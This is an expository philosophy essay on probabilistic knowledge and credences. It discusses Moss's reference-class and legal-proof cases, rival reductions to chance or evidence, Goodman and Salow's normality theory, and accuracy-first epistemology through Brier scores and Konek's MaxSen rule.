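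Moss thinks many credences that come from group frequencies have this problem. *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (Pettigrew 2017) illustrates her view with a case about death rates. About 0.7 percent of living people will die in the next year. You meet a man and, because he is a living person, adopt a credence of 0.007 that he will die within a year. But you also know that he is 35 and male, and you don't know the death rate among 35-year-olds or among men. For all you can tell, his death is 0.1 percent or 2 percent likely. So according to Moss, you don't know that it is 0.7 percent likely.

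A reference class is the group whose frequency you use to estimate a probability. Every person and every event belongs to a huge number of reference classes, so people who estimate AI risk from the record of past technologies can disagree about which technologies to count.

### Which alternatives matter

Moss relies here on the relevant alternatives theory of knowledge, which she also used to explain why the zoo visitor can usually ignore disguised mules. But in Alvin Goldman's example, a traveller drives through a county full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to stop at a real one. He doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, because there are fakes all around him and he can't tell them from real barns. Moss compares the other possible death rates to the fake barns.

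In the rodeo case, it matters what the jurors have to rule out. If they had to rule out that the man paid, they would have to be certain that he didn't, and hardly anyone could win a civil case, because even a witness who says she saw him on the fence could be mistaken.

It would be more reasonable to ask jurors to rule out that the spectator is *unlikely* to have climbed the fence. A good witness could help them do this, because once she has identified him, only something unusual would make it unlikely that he climbed. The headcount can't help, because he might belong to some group of spectators who nearly all paid. But witnesses belong to reference classes too, and jurors who know only that witnesses are right 80 percent of the time may not know how often they are right at night, or from fifty metres away. Moss therefore needs to explain why the possibility that the witness belongs to a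 less reliable class is less relevant than the possibility that the spectator belongs to a group who nearly all paid.

*The Reasonable and the Relevant* uses the same theory of knowledge to distinguish between how evidence can make a claim more likely and how it can address relevant ways the claim might be wrong. If the organisers found that 950 people had climbed the fence, the man would be much more likely to be one of them, but they still would have done nothing to check whether he was an exception. The essay proposes a model of legal standards of proof that doesn't use numbers. Presumably a stricter standard would require the court to rule out more ways it could be wrong, not just to reach a higher probability.

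### Legal proof and profiling

As Smartt explains, Moss keeps a probability threshold for each legal standard of proof and adds a requirement of knowledge. To find someone liable on the ordinary civil standard, jurors must have a credence above 0.5 that he is liable, and this credence must be knowledge. "Clear and convincing evidence" requires them to know that a higher probability holds, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" requires a higher one still.

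This solves a problem for people who think legal proof requires knowledge. A juror who is only slightly more confident than not that the man climbed the fence doesn't know that he climbed it, so it seemed the civil standard couldn't require knowledge. Moss can say that the juror has to know only that he *probably* climbed it.

Moss gives a similar account of what is wrong with racial profiling. Suppose a shop guard reads crime statistics and concludes from a customer's race that he is more likely than other people to steal. Even if the statistics are accurate and the guard's arithmetic is correct, Moss argues that his belief isn't knowledge, because he can't rule out that this customer is no more likely to steal than anyone else. She also holds that people should have only credences that are knowledge, so she can criticise the guard for his belief even if he never acts on it.

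### The rule of consideration

People do seem to get knowledge from statistics in other cases. Easwaran gives the example of knowing that a bird is yellow because 90 percent of the birds that make its call are yellow. Moss has to explain why statistics can give us knowledge about the bird but not about a spectator at a rodeo where 90 percent of the audience stole their seats.

Her answer is a moral norm she calls the rule of consideration. It says that we are often morally required to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the generalisations that apply to them. We have no such duty to birds. In the rodeo case, the rule requires the jurors to consider the possibility that this man is an exception. That possibility is therefore relevant, and because the headcount can't rule it out, the jurors don't know that he probably climbed the fence. The rule only determines which possibilities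 they have to consider, and the theory of knowledge determines whether they know, given those possibilities.

Greco objects that Moss has already made it too easy to know probabilities from statistics. In contexts where she counts each lottery ticket as a probable loser, people don't have to consider the possibility that a particular ticket is the winner. But then there should also be contexts where each spectator counts as a probable gatecrasher, and where jurors can truly say they know this about the defendant. The rule of consideration forbids them to say this, but it isn't obvious why breaking a moral rule should make what they say false.

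Greco thinks a moral restriction on context is the right kind of solution, but he finds this one less explanatory than one might hope. We are comfortable convicting people on direct evidence that could be wrong, so the rule can't always require jurors to consider every way the defendant might be innocent. The rule comes with no account of when it applies, so it can't be used to settle hard cases. DNA evidence seems to be one. Friedman and Turri describe a study by Jonathan Koehler, who found that people were more persuaded by DNA statistics presented as being about the suspect than by those presented as being about a population.

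The rule also doesn't help when morality isn't involved. You don't obviously wrong the 35-year-old man by giving him the average person's chance of dying, yet Moss says you lack knowledge there too. In *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, Smartt (2020) argues that Moss's account of legal proof depends crucially on the rule, and that we should reject the account.

### Averaging over reference classes

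Pettigrew agrees that the credence of 0.007 isn't knowledge, but he thinks it isn't justified either. He imagines identical twins, Charlie and Craig, whom he knows he can't reliably tell apart. If he sees one of them in the supermarket and believes it is Craig, his belief is unjustified, because he is aware of a relevant alternative that he can't rule out. The traveller among the fake barns, by contrast, doesn't know that the fakes are there. People who set a credence from a single group frequency usually know that other groups matter, so Bayesians can say what is wrong with these credences without the concept of probabilistic knowledge.

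Pettigrew's remedy is to take the other reference classes into account. You don't have to rule any of them out. Suppose you think the 35-year-old must belong to one of three groups, and your opinions about them look like this (the figures are invented):

| Group | Your credence that he belongs to it | Yearly death rate | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy non-smokers | 0.75 | 0.1% | 0.075% |
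| Healthy smokers | 0.20 | 0.3% | 0.060% |
| Seriously ill people | 0.05 | 4% | 0.200% |

You get your credence that he will die by multiplying each death rate by your credence that he belongs to the group, and adding up the results:

$$0.075\% + 0.060\% + 0.200\% = 0.335\%$$

This is less than half of the original 0.7 percent. You can also do this when you know someone's group but not the frequency within it. For example, the 4 percent could come from thinking that the death rate for serious illness is equally likely to be 2 percent or 6 percent.

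Pettigrew says this is the natural method for people who think in probabilities. Many Bayesians hold that you should never rule out anything possible, and should give remote possibilities a very low credence instead. If they are right, it is too demanding to require people to rule out alternatives before they can know a probability.

Moss could answer that an averaged credence might be justified without being knowledge, because you may have left out a group that matters. Perhaps the man has a dangerous heart condition that neither of you has thought of. Pettigrew replies that if you had to consider every factor that affects a probability, you could almost never know that probability when the stakes are high. You couldn't even know that rain is at least 50 percent likely in the next ten minutes, because hardly anyone understands everything that causes rain.

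This is a good reply to a very strict version of Moss's view, but a credence you reach by averaging can still be accurate only by luck. If the death rates in the table came from the honest assistant at a firm full of dishonest ones, your credence of 0.335 percent would be lucky in the same way as the credence about the flies. Pettigrew's reply therefore helps Moss's opponents explain cases like the 0.7 percent death rate, but not the case of the flies.

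Averaging also does little to explain the rodeo. Suppose the organisers know how many people climbed the fence in each part of the arena:

| Part of the arena | Spectators | Share who climbed | Number who climbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family seats | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| Main stand | 500 | 70% | 350 |
| Standing area | 200 | 95% | 190 |

Nobody knows where the man was, so the jurors should give the three areas credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.06 + 0.35 + 0.19 = 0.60, the same credence they started with. They have now taken the different groups into account, so by Pettigrew's standard their credence looks justified, and it is above 0.5. If they still shouldn't find the man liable, legal proof must require more than a justified credence above the threshold. Pettigrew was writing about personal decisions, not trials, so this isn't an objection to his argument. But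 this result makes the rodeo a better case for Moss than the death rate.

The extra requirement doesn't have to be knowledge. Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, argues that a court should find a defendant guilty if and only if it is rational to believe he is guilty. He uses Hannes Leitgeb's theory of rational belief, which roughly requires that the probability would stay high if you learned more. The jurors' 0.60 would fail this test, because it would fall to 0.20 if they learned that the man had a family seat. But a probability based on a witness's testimony could also fall sharply if they learned that she wasn't wearing her glasses. So Günther, like Moss, needs a way to decide which possibilities count.

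### When people say that someone knows

Friedman and Turri tested whether ordinary people treat statistical evidence as a source of knowledge. They recruited 838 people in the United States online. Each read one short story in which someone forms a true belief, and then chose whether the character "knows" it or "only believes" it. Participants also said whether the belief was justified and whether there had been any chance of error.

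In one experiment, Abigail sees a stranger's lottery ticket and says it is a loser, or sees a striped animal and says it is a zebra and not a painted mule. In another, Mary decides that a dancing bear is real, either by considering the odds or by looking carefully. Ellen learns that the mafia has rigged a lottery, leaving her a one in ten million chance of winning. She concludes that she lost because of the odds in one version and because of the rigging in the other, but has the same information in both.

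The other stories compared information about a group with information about one member of it. In one, Luigi's device gave a one in ten million chance that soil was of a certain type, based either on a list for the region or on a test of his own soil. Three more, about a spider plant, an ancient bowl and a beret, used a probability of 99 percent.

| Story | Participants | "Knows", from odds or group information | "Knows", from other evidence |
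| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery ticket or zebra | 138 | 11% | 78% (at a zoo), 73% (on a farm) |
| Dancing bear | 67 | 42% | 74% |
| Rigged lottery | 155 | 14% | 35% |
| Soil | 113 | 27% | 48% |
| Spider plant | 126 | 49% | 68% |
| Bowl | 115 | 52% | 46% |
| Beret | 124 | 42% | 61% |

The difference was statistically significant in every story except the one about the bowl. At least 83 percent of participants in every condition called the belief justified, and at least 70 percent accepted that there had been a chance of error. So people weren't denying knowledge just because they thought the belief was unjustified, or because it could have been wrong.

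These results support Moss less than they might seem to. Participants said whether Abigail knew that the ticket was a loser, not whether she knew that it was *probably* a loser. Someone who thinks that only full beliefs can be knowledge could accept all the answers. The results also suggest that the rule of consideration can't explain everything, because nobody has a moral duty to treat soil or berets as individuals.

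Friedman and Turri suggest that people may want the evidence for a belief to be caused by the fact that makes it true. Luigi's soil affects the result of his soil test, but not the list's information about the region. The rodeo case fits this suggestion well. The man's presence on the fence causes the witness to report seeing him there, but the headcount would barely have changed if he had paid, with 599 people who hadn't paid instead of 600.

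It fits the death rate less well, because a death next year can't cause any evidence today. You still seem to learn something about this man in particular from a heart scan, presumably because the disease it shows could also kill him. But then seeing him smoke should also count as evidence about him in particular, since smoking could kill him too, yet you would be learning a group frequency, the death rate among smokers.

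## Reducing probabilistic knowledge to knowledge of chance or evidence

Nobody doubts that people can know ordinary facts, such as the death rate among smokers. Conservative philosophers hope to show that all knowledge of probabilities is knowledge of ordinary facts. On their view, someone who knows that rain is 0.6 likely knows either that the chance of rain is 0.6 or that some body of evidence supports rain to degree 0.6. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, for example, appeal to this kind of knowledge to explain how uncertain people can still act on what they know.

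The main attraction is that these propositions are true or false in the usual way. If the data available at nine this morning supported rain to degree 0.6, that stays true even if the day turns out dry. We can say Lucy knew that her evidence strongly supported losing the lottery, and we don't have to take this back when we hear that she won. Ann can look at her coin without expecting to end up with a false belief, because what her evidence supported before she looked is a separate fact from what it supports afterwards.

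In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) defends the view that every credence is fundamentally a thought about evidential probability. He says that if credences are beliefs in ordinary propositions, it is no mystery how they could be knowledge, though someone still has to explain how claims about evidential probability could be objectively true. Lennertz is moderately optimistic that there is a fact about, for example, how strongly our evidence supports the claim that it rained in Rome on the first of January in the year 0.

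### Four attempts with evidence

Moss considers several versions of the evidential view and rejects them all. On the simplest version, your credence is knowledge when you know that it equals the evidential probability. Sue, whose nerves came from a drug, is a counterexample. She can know that her evidence makes it likely that she is attracted to someone, and match her credence to that probability, without knowing that she is probably attracted to them.

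This version also requires more precision than people usually have. We could require only that you know your credence is *close* to the evidential probability, but then you could know several things and fail to know what obviously follows from them. Suppose "close" means within 0.03, and you give each of ten horses a credence of 0.10 of winning a race. The evidence supports each of the first five to degree 0.08 and each of the others to degree 0.12. Your credence in each horse is close enough, so you could know that each of the first five is 0.10 likely to win. It follows that the winner is 0.50 likely to be one of those five. But the evidence supports this only to degree 0.40, and your credence is too far from that to be knowledge.

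A more promising reduction uses your best estimate of the evidential probability, which is the average of the values it might have, weighted by how likely you think each value is. Perhaps your credence is knowledge when you know that it matches this estimate. Moss objects that some thinkers can't estimate evidential probabilities at all. A small child who sees black clouds may know that it will probably rain, though she can't estimate how strongly anything supports anything else.

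On the last version, you know something is likely when you know that your evidence makes it likely that it is likely. In Moss's counterexample, experts on smoking have misled an official. His evidence from them makes it likely that a certain claim is likely, but he doesn't know that the claim is likely. Simple arithmetic also shows that a claim can be likely to be likely without being likely overall. If it is 0.6 likely that a claim is 0.6 likely, and otherwise the claim is certainly false, its overall probability is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

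The child is the easiest of these cases for a conservative to handle, since people often know things they couldn't put in a theorist's terms. Sue and the official are harder, because both can be completely right about what their evidence supports and still lack something else.

### Evidence as everything you know

Whether Sue's credence really matches her evidence depends on what her evidence is. Timothy Williamson identifies a person's evidence with everything she knows. To calculate an evidential probability, Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, starts with a prior probability function and conditionalizes it on her total knowledge:

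$$P_w(\text{rain}) = P_{\text{prior}}(\text{rain} \mid K_w)$$

Here $K_w$ is the set of worlds compatible with everything she knows at world $w$.

This allows a conservative to say that some lucky credences don't match the evidence after all. Take the man who ordered flies by mail and got a letter giving a probability of 0.8. If every assistant at the firm were honest, he would know that somebody had examined his flies, and this would be part of his evidence. At the firm with dishonest assistants, he knows only what the letter says. Suppose this leaves a probability of 0.1 that nobody looked, in which case the flies are only 0.3 likely to be of the right species. His evidence then supports

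$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$$

So a credence of 0.8 would be right at the honest firm and slightly too high at the other one.

This reply works only for exact numbers. The man's evidence makes it *likely* that the flies are of that species, because 0.75 is more than a half. Sue's belief doesn't involve an exact number either. Her evidence includes the fact that she is nervous, which is enough to make attraction likely. It doesn't include the claim that attraction is making her nervous, because that claim is false and so she can't know it.

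Williamson's account also implies that people can be badly wrong about what their own evidence supports. His model has three possibilities in a row, which we can think of as three places where a distant lamp might be. All three are equally likely beforehand. An observer with poor eyesight can rule out a place only if it isn't next to the lamp's actual position.

| Where the lamp is | Places she can't rule out | Evidential probability that it isn't on the right |
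| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Left, middle | 1 |
| Middle | Left, middle, right | 2/3 |
| Right | Middle, right | 1/2 |

If the lamp is on the left, she knows that it isn't on the right. But for all she knows, it is in the middle, and if it were there, she wouldn't know that it isn't on the right. So the probability on her evidence that she knows this is only 1/2. In larger models of the same kind, Williamson can make that probability as close to 0 as he likes.

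Her best estimate of the evidential probability is also wrong. Her evidence leaves left and middle equally likely, so her estimate is the average of 1 and 2/3, which is 5/6, but the true probability is 1. If she followed the proposal about best estimates, she would be less confident than her evidence warrants about something she knows.

This is a problem for the conservative. The observer doesn't know that the evidential probability is 1, because she can't rule out that it is 2/3. If real people are like her, they will rarely know exact evidential probabilities, even when their credences are exactly right. A forecaster who seems to know that rain is 0.6 likely might know only that her evidence supports rain to a degree between 0.5 and 0.7.

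### Letting the evidence vary

Buchanan and Dogramaci have a version of the evidential view that handles Sue better. They hold that whether rain is likely depends on a body of evidence, but that a belief that rain is likely isn't about anybody's evidence, and the believer doesn't have to think about that evidence. They compare it to the beliefs of two children in different time zones who both think it is noon. Whether each child is right depends on that child's time zone, but neither child needs any beliefs about time zones.

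Their truth conditions have two parts. A world $w$ settles how plausible rain is before any evidence comes in, and $i$ is a body of evidence. The claim that rain is 0.6 likely is true at the pair $\langle w, i \rangle$ when

$$E_w(\text{rain} \mid i) = 0.6$$

When you judge whether a probability claim is true, you should use your own present evidence, no matter who made the claim or when. This is a form of the relativism about truth that MacFarlane defends. It explains how two forecasters with different data can disagree, since no single body of evidence makes both right.

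It also separates believing that something is likely from believing that it is likely *on this evidence*. Buchanan and Dogramaci say that only the first is essentially connected to action, while the second is mainly useful for judging whether an opinion is rational. So they can say that Sue knows what her evidence supports but doesn't know that she is probably attracted to anyone.

But Buchanan and Dogramaci have to give up much of what made the conservative view attractive. Like Moss, they have to call Lucy's old belief false now that we know she won, and on their view Ann again has to expect that looking at the coin will give her a false belief. They do offer a fuller account of truth than Moss does, and they suspect that a philosopher could combine it with her account of contents.

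Buchanan and Dogramaci also agree with Moss that proof by cases can fail for probabilities. Suppose you know only that at least one of Arshile's two children is a girl. The probability that both are girls is 1/3, because three combinations are left and only one of them has two girls. But if the older child is a girl, the probability is 1/2, and the same is true if the younger child is a girl. At least one of these must be the case, so proof by cases would wrongly give 1/2. Buchanan and Dogramaci think that everyone has to reject this reasoning. They explain the failure by saying that believing one of these conditionals is just having a conditional credence, and conditional credences have to obey the laws of probability.

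Schwarz objects that they have turned a rule about how people ought to think into a definition. We can imagine someone who is very confident of something and bets heavily on it while judging that all the relevant evidence makes it improbable. He may be irrational, but we understand the description. If being confident just *were* believing that the evidential probability is high, the description should make no sense.

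Schwarz proposes a repair that replaces the evidence with any probability function. This seems to fix the problem, but the functions that make "rain is 0.6 likely" true are then the same ones that Moss includes in the content of that sentence. A conservative who accepts the repair has more or less adopted Moss's view of what people believe.

### Evidence that nobody can read

Lennertz discusses another difficulty for the evidential view, which comes from Jason Konek. Amy is wondering whether her package has arrived. She knows that it was delivered if and only if the prime number $2^{82{,}589{,}933} - 1$ ends in 1 or 3. Large primes can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and she hasn't done the calculation, so she has a credence of 0.5 that the package is there. But her evidence already settles the matter, and she knows this. So she believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, and certainly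 not 0.5. (It is 1. The last digits of powers of two go round in a cycle of 2, 4, 8, 6, and this power ends in 2, so the prime ends in 1.)

Buchanan and Dogramaci discuss a similar case, in which a meteorologist knows that her data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but settles on 0.5 because a drug has disrupted her ability to interpret them. They reply that her total evidence includes the fact that she took the drug, and that 0.5 may be the correct probability given all of it. This is plausible for the meteorologist but works less well for Amy, because her evidence entails the answer and would still entail it if we added facts about what she has and hasn't worked out. To give the delivery a probability of 0.5, Buchanan and Dogramaci would have to let evidential probabilities break the usual rules, which give a probability of 1 to anything the evidence entails.

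Lennertz's own answer is that Amy *accepts* that the evidential probability is 0.5 for the purpose of deciding what to do, but doesn't *believe* it. People often do this. You might use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, though you believe Einstein's are more accurate. In another of his examples, Zelda keeps getting either $45 or $55 when she calculates a complicated tip. Her parking meter is running out, so she tells her friends to split $50, though she is sure that figure is wrong.

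Lennertz leaves open whether Amy's acceptance is a credence or whether we only mistake it for one. Either way, she can bet and plan sensibly. But neither option helps a conservative about *knowledge*, because Amy is sure that the proposition she accepts is false and so can't know it. Yet if Ann knows that her covered coin is 0.5 likely to have landed heads, Amy seems to know the same sort of thing about her package. A conservative could insist that only Ann has knowledge, because Amy could find her answer by arithmetic. That may be right, but Ann could also find her answer, by lifting her hand and looking at the coin.

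### Knowing the chances

Chance looks like a firmer basis for probabilistic knowledge, because everyone agrees that known chances should guide credences. David Lewis called this the Principal Principle. As *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* quotes him, a rational person who knew that an event had a 50 percent chance would be 50 percent confident of it, almost no matter what else she knew. He says "almost" because she might have reliable news from the future. Leaving such news aside, if $C$ is her initial credence function, then

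$$C(\text{decay} \mid \text{the chance of decay is } n) = n$$

Moss endorses a version of the principle for knowledge. Roughly, if you set your credence in something at $n$ because you know that its chance is $n$, and you have no information from the future, then your credence is knowledge. So a physicist who knows that a radium atom has about a 0.0004 chance of decaying within a year, and sets her credence to match, knows that the atom is about 0.0004 likely to decay in that time.

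This isn't plausibly the only way to know a probability, though a conservative would like to say it is. Suppose a physicist has an atom but can't remember which of two kinds she ordered, and thinks them equally likely. One kind has a 0.2 chance of decaying within the hour, and the other has a 0.6 chance. Her credence that the atom will decay within the hour should be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. If this credence is knowledge, it isn't knowledge of the atom's chance of decaying, because she is certain that the chance is not 0.4. Daniel Drucker's time traveller case, in which the traveller's news about the coin leaves its chance at 0.5, raises a similar problem.

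Past events cause more trouble, because their chance is now 0 or 1 and, as with the flies, there may be no earlier chance that matches the right credence. Suppose Amy is wondering whether an ordinary package came this morning. The chance of delivery was 0.9 at breakfast, but a neighbour then told her that the van had broken down in the area, which reduced her credence to 0.5. The chance itself may never have been 0.5. Schimmelpfennig's relativist account of chance would let us evaluate Lucy's belief relative to the time before the draw, but it isn't obvious what time we could use for Amy's.

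The reduction to chance has similar trouble with one-off future events. Analysts can argue about how likely two governments are to sign a treaty next year without agreeing that the signing has an objective chance. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the chance may already be 0 or 1. Replacing chance with frequency doesn't help, because it isn't obvious which past treaties to count.

Alan Hájek makes a bolder use of chance in an unpublished paper, *A Puzzle about Degree of Belief*. He suggests that a credence succeeds in representing the world by matching the chance, just as a belief succeeds by being true. The believer needs no opinion about chances, so the account can apply to children and dogs. It also gives credences a standard of correctness under which they can be nearly correct. In the earlier example, Smith had a credence of 0.25 in rain, Brown had 0.1, and the day stayed dry.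 If the chance of rain was 0.25, Hájek can say that Smith's credence was exactly right and Brown's was 0.15 too low.

Hájek's standard would be very useful for Moss's purposes where chances exist. Factivity would mean that a credence can be knowledge only if it matches the chance, and safety would mean that it couldn't easily have failed to match. But the analogy with full belief is weakest for the physicist with the forgotten order. Her credence of 0.4 is certain to be wrong by Hájek's standard, yet she would be foolish to change it to 0.2 or 0.6. Full belief has nothing quite like this, since nobody should hold a belief she is certain is false.

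### From probability to knowledge

Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow work in the opposite direction, using probability to explain ordinary knowledge, specifically inductive knowledge, which goes beyond your evidence. Their *Epistemology Normalized* (2022) introduces the idea with Bjorn, who steps on a cheap scale that reads 175.4 pounds. The reading is part of his evidence, but he also learns roughly how much he weighs, because his knowledge rules out situations much less normal than his actual one, such as those in which the scale is wildly wrong.

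Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, define normality in terms of probability, relative to a question, a body of evidence and a threshold such as 0.99. The more probable an answer is on the evidence, the more normal the situations in which it is true. To find out what someone should believe, you list the answers from most to least probable and count down the list, keeping ties together, until their total probability reaches the threshold. She believes that the true answer is one of those counted. If no answer is more probable than the true one, she also knows that it is one of those counted.

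Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that it lands heads within six flips is $1 - 1/64$, or about 0.984, which is too low for an observer to believe that it will. The probability for seven flips is $1 - 1/128$, or about 0.992, which is high enough. So she believes that the coin will land heads within seven flips, and if the first flip lands heads, she knew beforehand that heads would come within seven. If the first flip lands tails, she believes that heads will come within the next seven flips, but no longer believes that it will come by flip seven.

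As with Moss's partitions, what someone can know depends on which question is asked. If we ask which ticket will win a fair lottery, all the answers are equally probable, and nobody can know that any particular ticket will lose. If we ask only whether Lucy's ticket will win, the answer "no" easily passes the threshold, and Lucy can know it when it is true. *Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2023) describes the resulting beliefs as closed under entailment, sufficiently probable on the evidence, and sensitive to how probable the rival answers are.

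This sensitivity can have strange effects. Imagine a lottery in which Alice has 999 tickets and a million other people have 1,000 each. If we ask who will win, the theory implies that we can know Alice will lose, if she does, because each of the others is slightly more likely to win than she is and their combined probability easily passes the threshold. But it doesn't imply that we can know this about anyone with 1,000 tickets. Goodman and Salow admit that this is odd and prefer a stricter rule, on which one answer counts as sufficiently more normal than another only if it is also much more probable by itself.

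Conservatives can use this theory to explain how people come to know chances. Goodman and Salow say that if you watch enough rolls of a die, you can learn how many of its sides are red, and so learn the chance of red on each roll. They don't claim to explain all knowledge, since they take evidence for granted and count it as something you already know. They also distinguish evidence from other knowledge differently from Williamson, who holds that anything you know has an evidential probability of 1. On their theory, the observer can know that the coin will land heads within seven flips while the evidential probability of this stays at about 0.992.

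But their theory doesn't turn middling credences into knowledge. Suppose you have learned that two of the die's six sides are red, and someone rolls it under a cup. You know the chance of red on each roll, and your credence that a red side is up is 1/3. If we ask whether it is red, the more probable answer is "no", but its probability is only 2/3, far below the threshold. So on their account, all you know about the colour is that it is either red or not.

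## Accuracy and knowledge as aims for degrees of belief

If a credence of 1/3 that the die shows red can't be knowledge, perhaps people with such credences should aim at something else. James Joyce, Richard Pettigrew and other "accuracy-first" epistemologists think this aim is accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. In *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Pettigrew (2018) derives the main rules of Bayesian epistemology from this aim and some general principles of rational choice. If this works, epistemologists can explain what is wrong with many bad credences without asking whether those credences are knowledge.

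### Scoring a credence

A scoring rule measures how far a credence is from the outcome. The most popular one is the Brier score, which squares that distance. A credence of $p$ in rain scores $(1-p)^2$ if it rains and $p^2$ if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

Someone with a credence of 0.2 in rain will therefore score 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. She thinks rain is 0.2 likely, so she expects a score of

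$$0.2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.16$$

If she moved to 0.3, she would score 0.49 or 0.09. Given her current degree of belief, her expected score would be 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.17, which is worse. In general, she expects a move from $p$ to $x$ to worsen her score by $(x-p)^2$, so she always expects the best score from keeping her current degree of belief. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

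The unsquared distance from the outcome is not strictly proper. By that measure, she expects a score of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if she stays at 0.2, but only 0.2 if she moves to 0. She would expect to become more accurate by ruling out rain, although she has learned nothing about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports Joyce's argument against such rules. He holds that any coherent set of credences could be the only rational response to some evidence, and that an improper rule would sometimes let people with that evidence move to other credences.

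Strictly proper scoring rules can still disagree about which credences are more accurate. Suppose the flag of Suriname has one star, and two people are sure that it has two or three. The first is certain that it has two, and the second gives two and three a credence of 0.5 each. The second person has the better Brier score, 1.5 against 2, since lower is better. But Graham Oddie argues that the first person is closer to the truth, because two is closer to one than three is. Some scoring rules give credit for near misses, so anyone who says that credences should be accurate still has to say what kind of accuracy matters.

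### Why credences should be coherent

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Her credences are incoherent, because they add up to 0.8. Here are her total Brier scores, compared with those of a coherent neighbour:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Total score if it rains | Total score if it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 |
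| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |

The neighbour does better whatever the weather. Dominance, a basic principle of rational choice, forbids choosing an option when another is certain to turn out better. Mathematicians have proved that, under the Brier score or any other continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is certain to score better, and that no set is certain to score better than a coherent one. So accuracy gives people a reason to be coherent even if they never bet.

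Pettigrew gets other rules by changing the principle of choice. If you choose how to respond to evidence by maximizing your expected accuracy, you will plan to conditionalize. If you are extremely cautious and choose the credences with the best worst-case score, you will spread your credence evenly when you have no evidence.

Meacham discusses Easwaran and Branden Fitelson's worry about whether accuracy can also explain why credences should fit the evidence. Suppose the person with credences of 0.2 and 0.6 knows that the chance of rain is 0.2. She should then keep her credence in rain and raise the other to 0.8. But this pair would score 1.28 if it rained, worse than her current 1.00. Every pair that scores better than hers whether or not it rains changes her credence in rain, which already matched the chance.

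Pettigrew answers this case by saying that a credence is irrational if, on every chance function you think possible, some alternative has higher expected accuracy. With a known chance of 0.2, the correct pair of credences, 0.2 and 0.8, has the best expected score, 0.32, compared with 0.34 for the neighbour's and 0.36 for hers. This doesn't help with evidence that has no bearing on chances. Conditionalization is a rule for responding to such evidence, but it depends on the credences you started with, and accuracy does little to restrict those unless you accept the very cautious principle.

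### Accurate guesses

Suppose the forecaster who studied the pressure charts has a credence of 0.6 in rain, the one who had a dream has a credence of 0.99, and it rains. The first scores 0.16 and the dreamer scores 0.0001, so the dreamer was far more accurate.

An accuracy-first epistemologist can call this luck, and say that the first forecaster had good reason to expect the dreamer to do badly. But if the dreamer is coherent and the scoring rule is strictly proper, he expected his own credences to be the most accurate, as every coherent person does. To criticise him, we need to say that his evidence didn't support 0.99. That is a claim about justification, which accuracy-first epistemologists would have to derive from accuracy.

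A justified credence can be accurate merely by luck. *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* (Konek 2016) adapts a case from Linda Zagzebski in which Mary comes home, sees a man slumped in a chair by the fire, and tells her daughter that Daddy is probably asleep. The man is her husband's brother, who looks like him and who she thought was abroad. But her husband happens to be asleep too, in another chair that she can't see.

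### Accuracy through skill

Konek argues that a credence is knowledge only if its accuracy comes from cognitive skill. He imagines two doctors, Jim and Betsy, who see a man with chest pain and have the same evidence. Betsy spreads her credence fairly evenly over the possible causes. Jim has a hunch that the man is hyperventilating, so he gives that a much higher credence than the rest. They run some tests, update on the results, and both become confident that the man is hyperventilating, which he is. Jim ends up slightly more accurate than Betsy, but largely because his hunch was right, while Betsy is accurate because of the tests.

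Konek defines skill as reasoning in such a way that your evidence explains, to the greatest degree possible, how accurate your credences are. Konek uses the example of a doctor to show why skill isn't just a reliable tendency to form accurate credences. The doctor's patient has locked herself in her flat, and the doctor can only talk to her through the door. She should therefore spread her credence over many illnesses, most of which the patient doesn't have. Her credences will be inaccurate, but any skilled doctor would have roughly the same ones. Konek's definition also gives the right result for Mary, because seeing her brother-in-law doesn't explain why she was right about her husband.

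Skilfully formed credences are normally safe, but Konek shows that a credence can have either property without the other. An election forecaster might read the polls expertly but be right only because the thugs who were going to drug her candidate's supporters slipped on the ice. Her credence is skilful but not safe. Another forecaster might have no idea how to read polls and still have a safe credence, because a rich friend pays voters to make her predictions come true.

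Konek calls a credence "safe" if it could not easily have been wildly inaccurate. This definition handles Ann's covered coin well, since a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 however the coin landed. It does less well with Lottie, who is 99.9 percent confident that her lottery ticket will lose. If her ticket could easily have won, her credence could easily have been wildly inaccurate, so on this account she doesn't know that she will probably lose.

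### A rule for choosing where to start

Konek uses his account of skill to work out what credences people should have before an experiment. He needs a way to tell whether someone's accuracy afterwards is due to the evidence or to a lucky hunch. He proposes that a past fact helps explain a later event only if it helps explain why the event had the chance it did.

He illustrates this with a Mars rover that can't see until it drops its heat shield. If the rover is good at landing, it has about the same chance of touching down near its target whether it drops the shield directly above the target or half a mile to the north. So its position when it dropped the shield doesn't explain why it landed well. Similarly, if your credences can be expected to end up equally accurate whichever hypothesis is true, it doesn't matter whether you started out favouring the true one.

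Konek calls his rule MaxSen, for "maximum sensitivity". You begin with all the coherent credences that fit your existing evidence and treat known chances correctly. For each hypothesis $i$, you calculate $E_i$, the inaccuracy you could be expected to have after the experiment if that hypothesis were true. You then choose the starting credences that minimise

$$\max_i E_i - \min_i E_i$$

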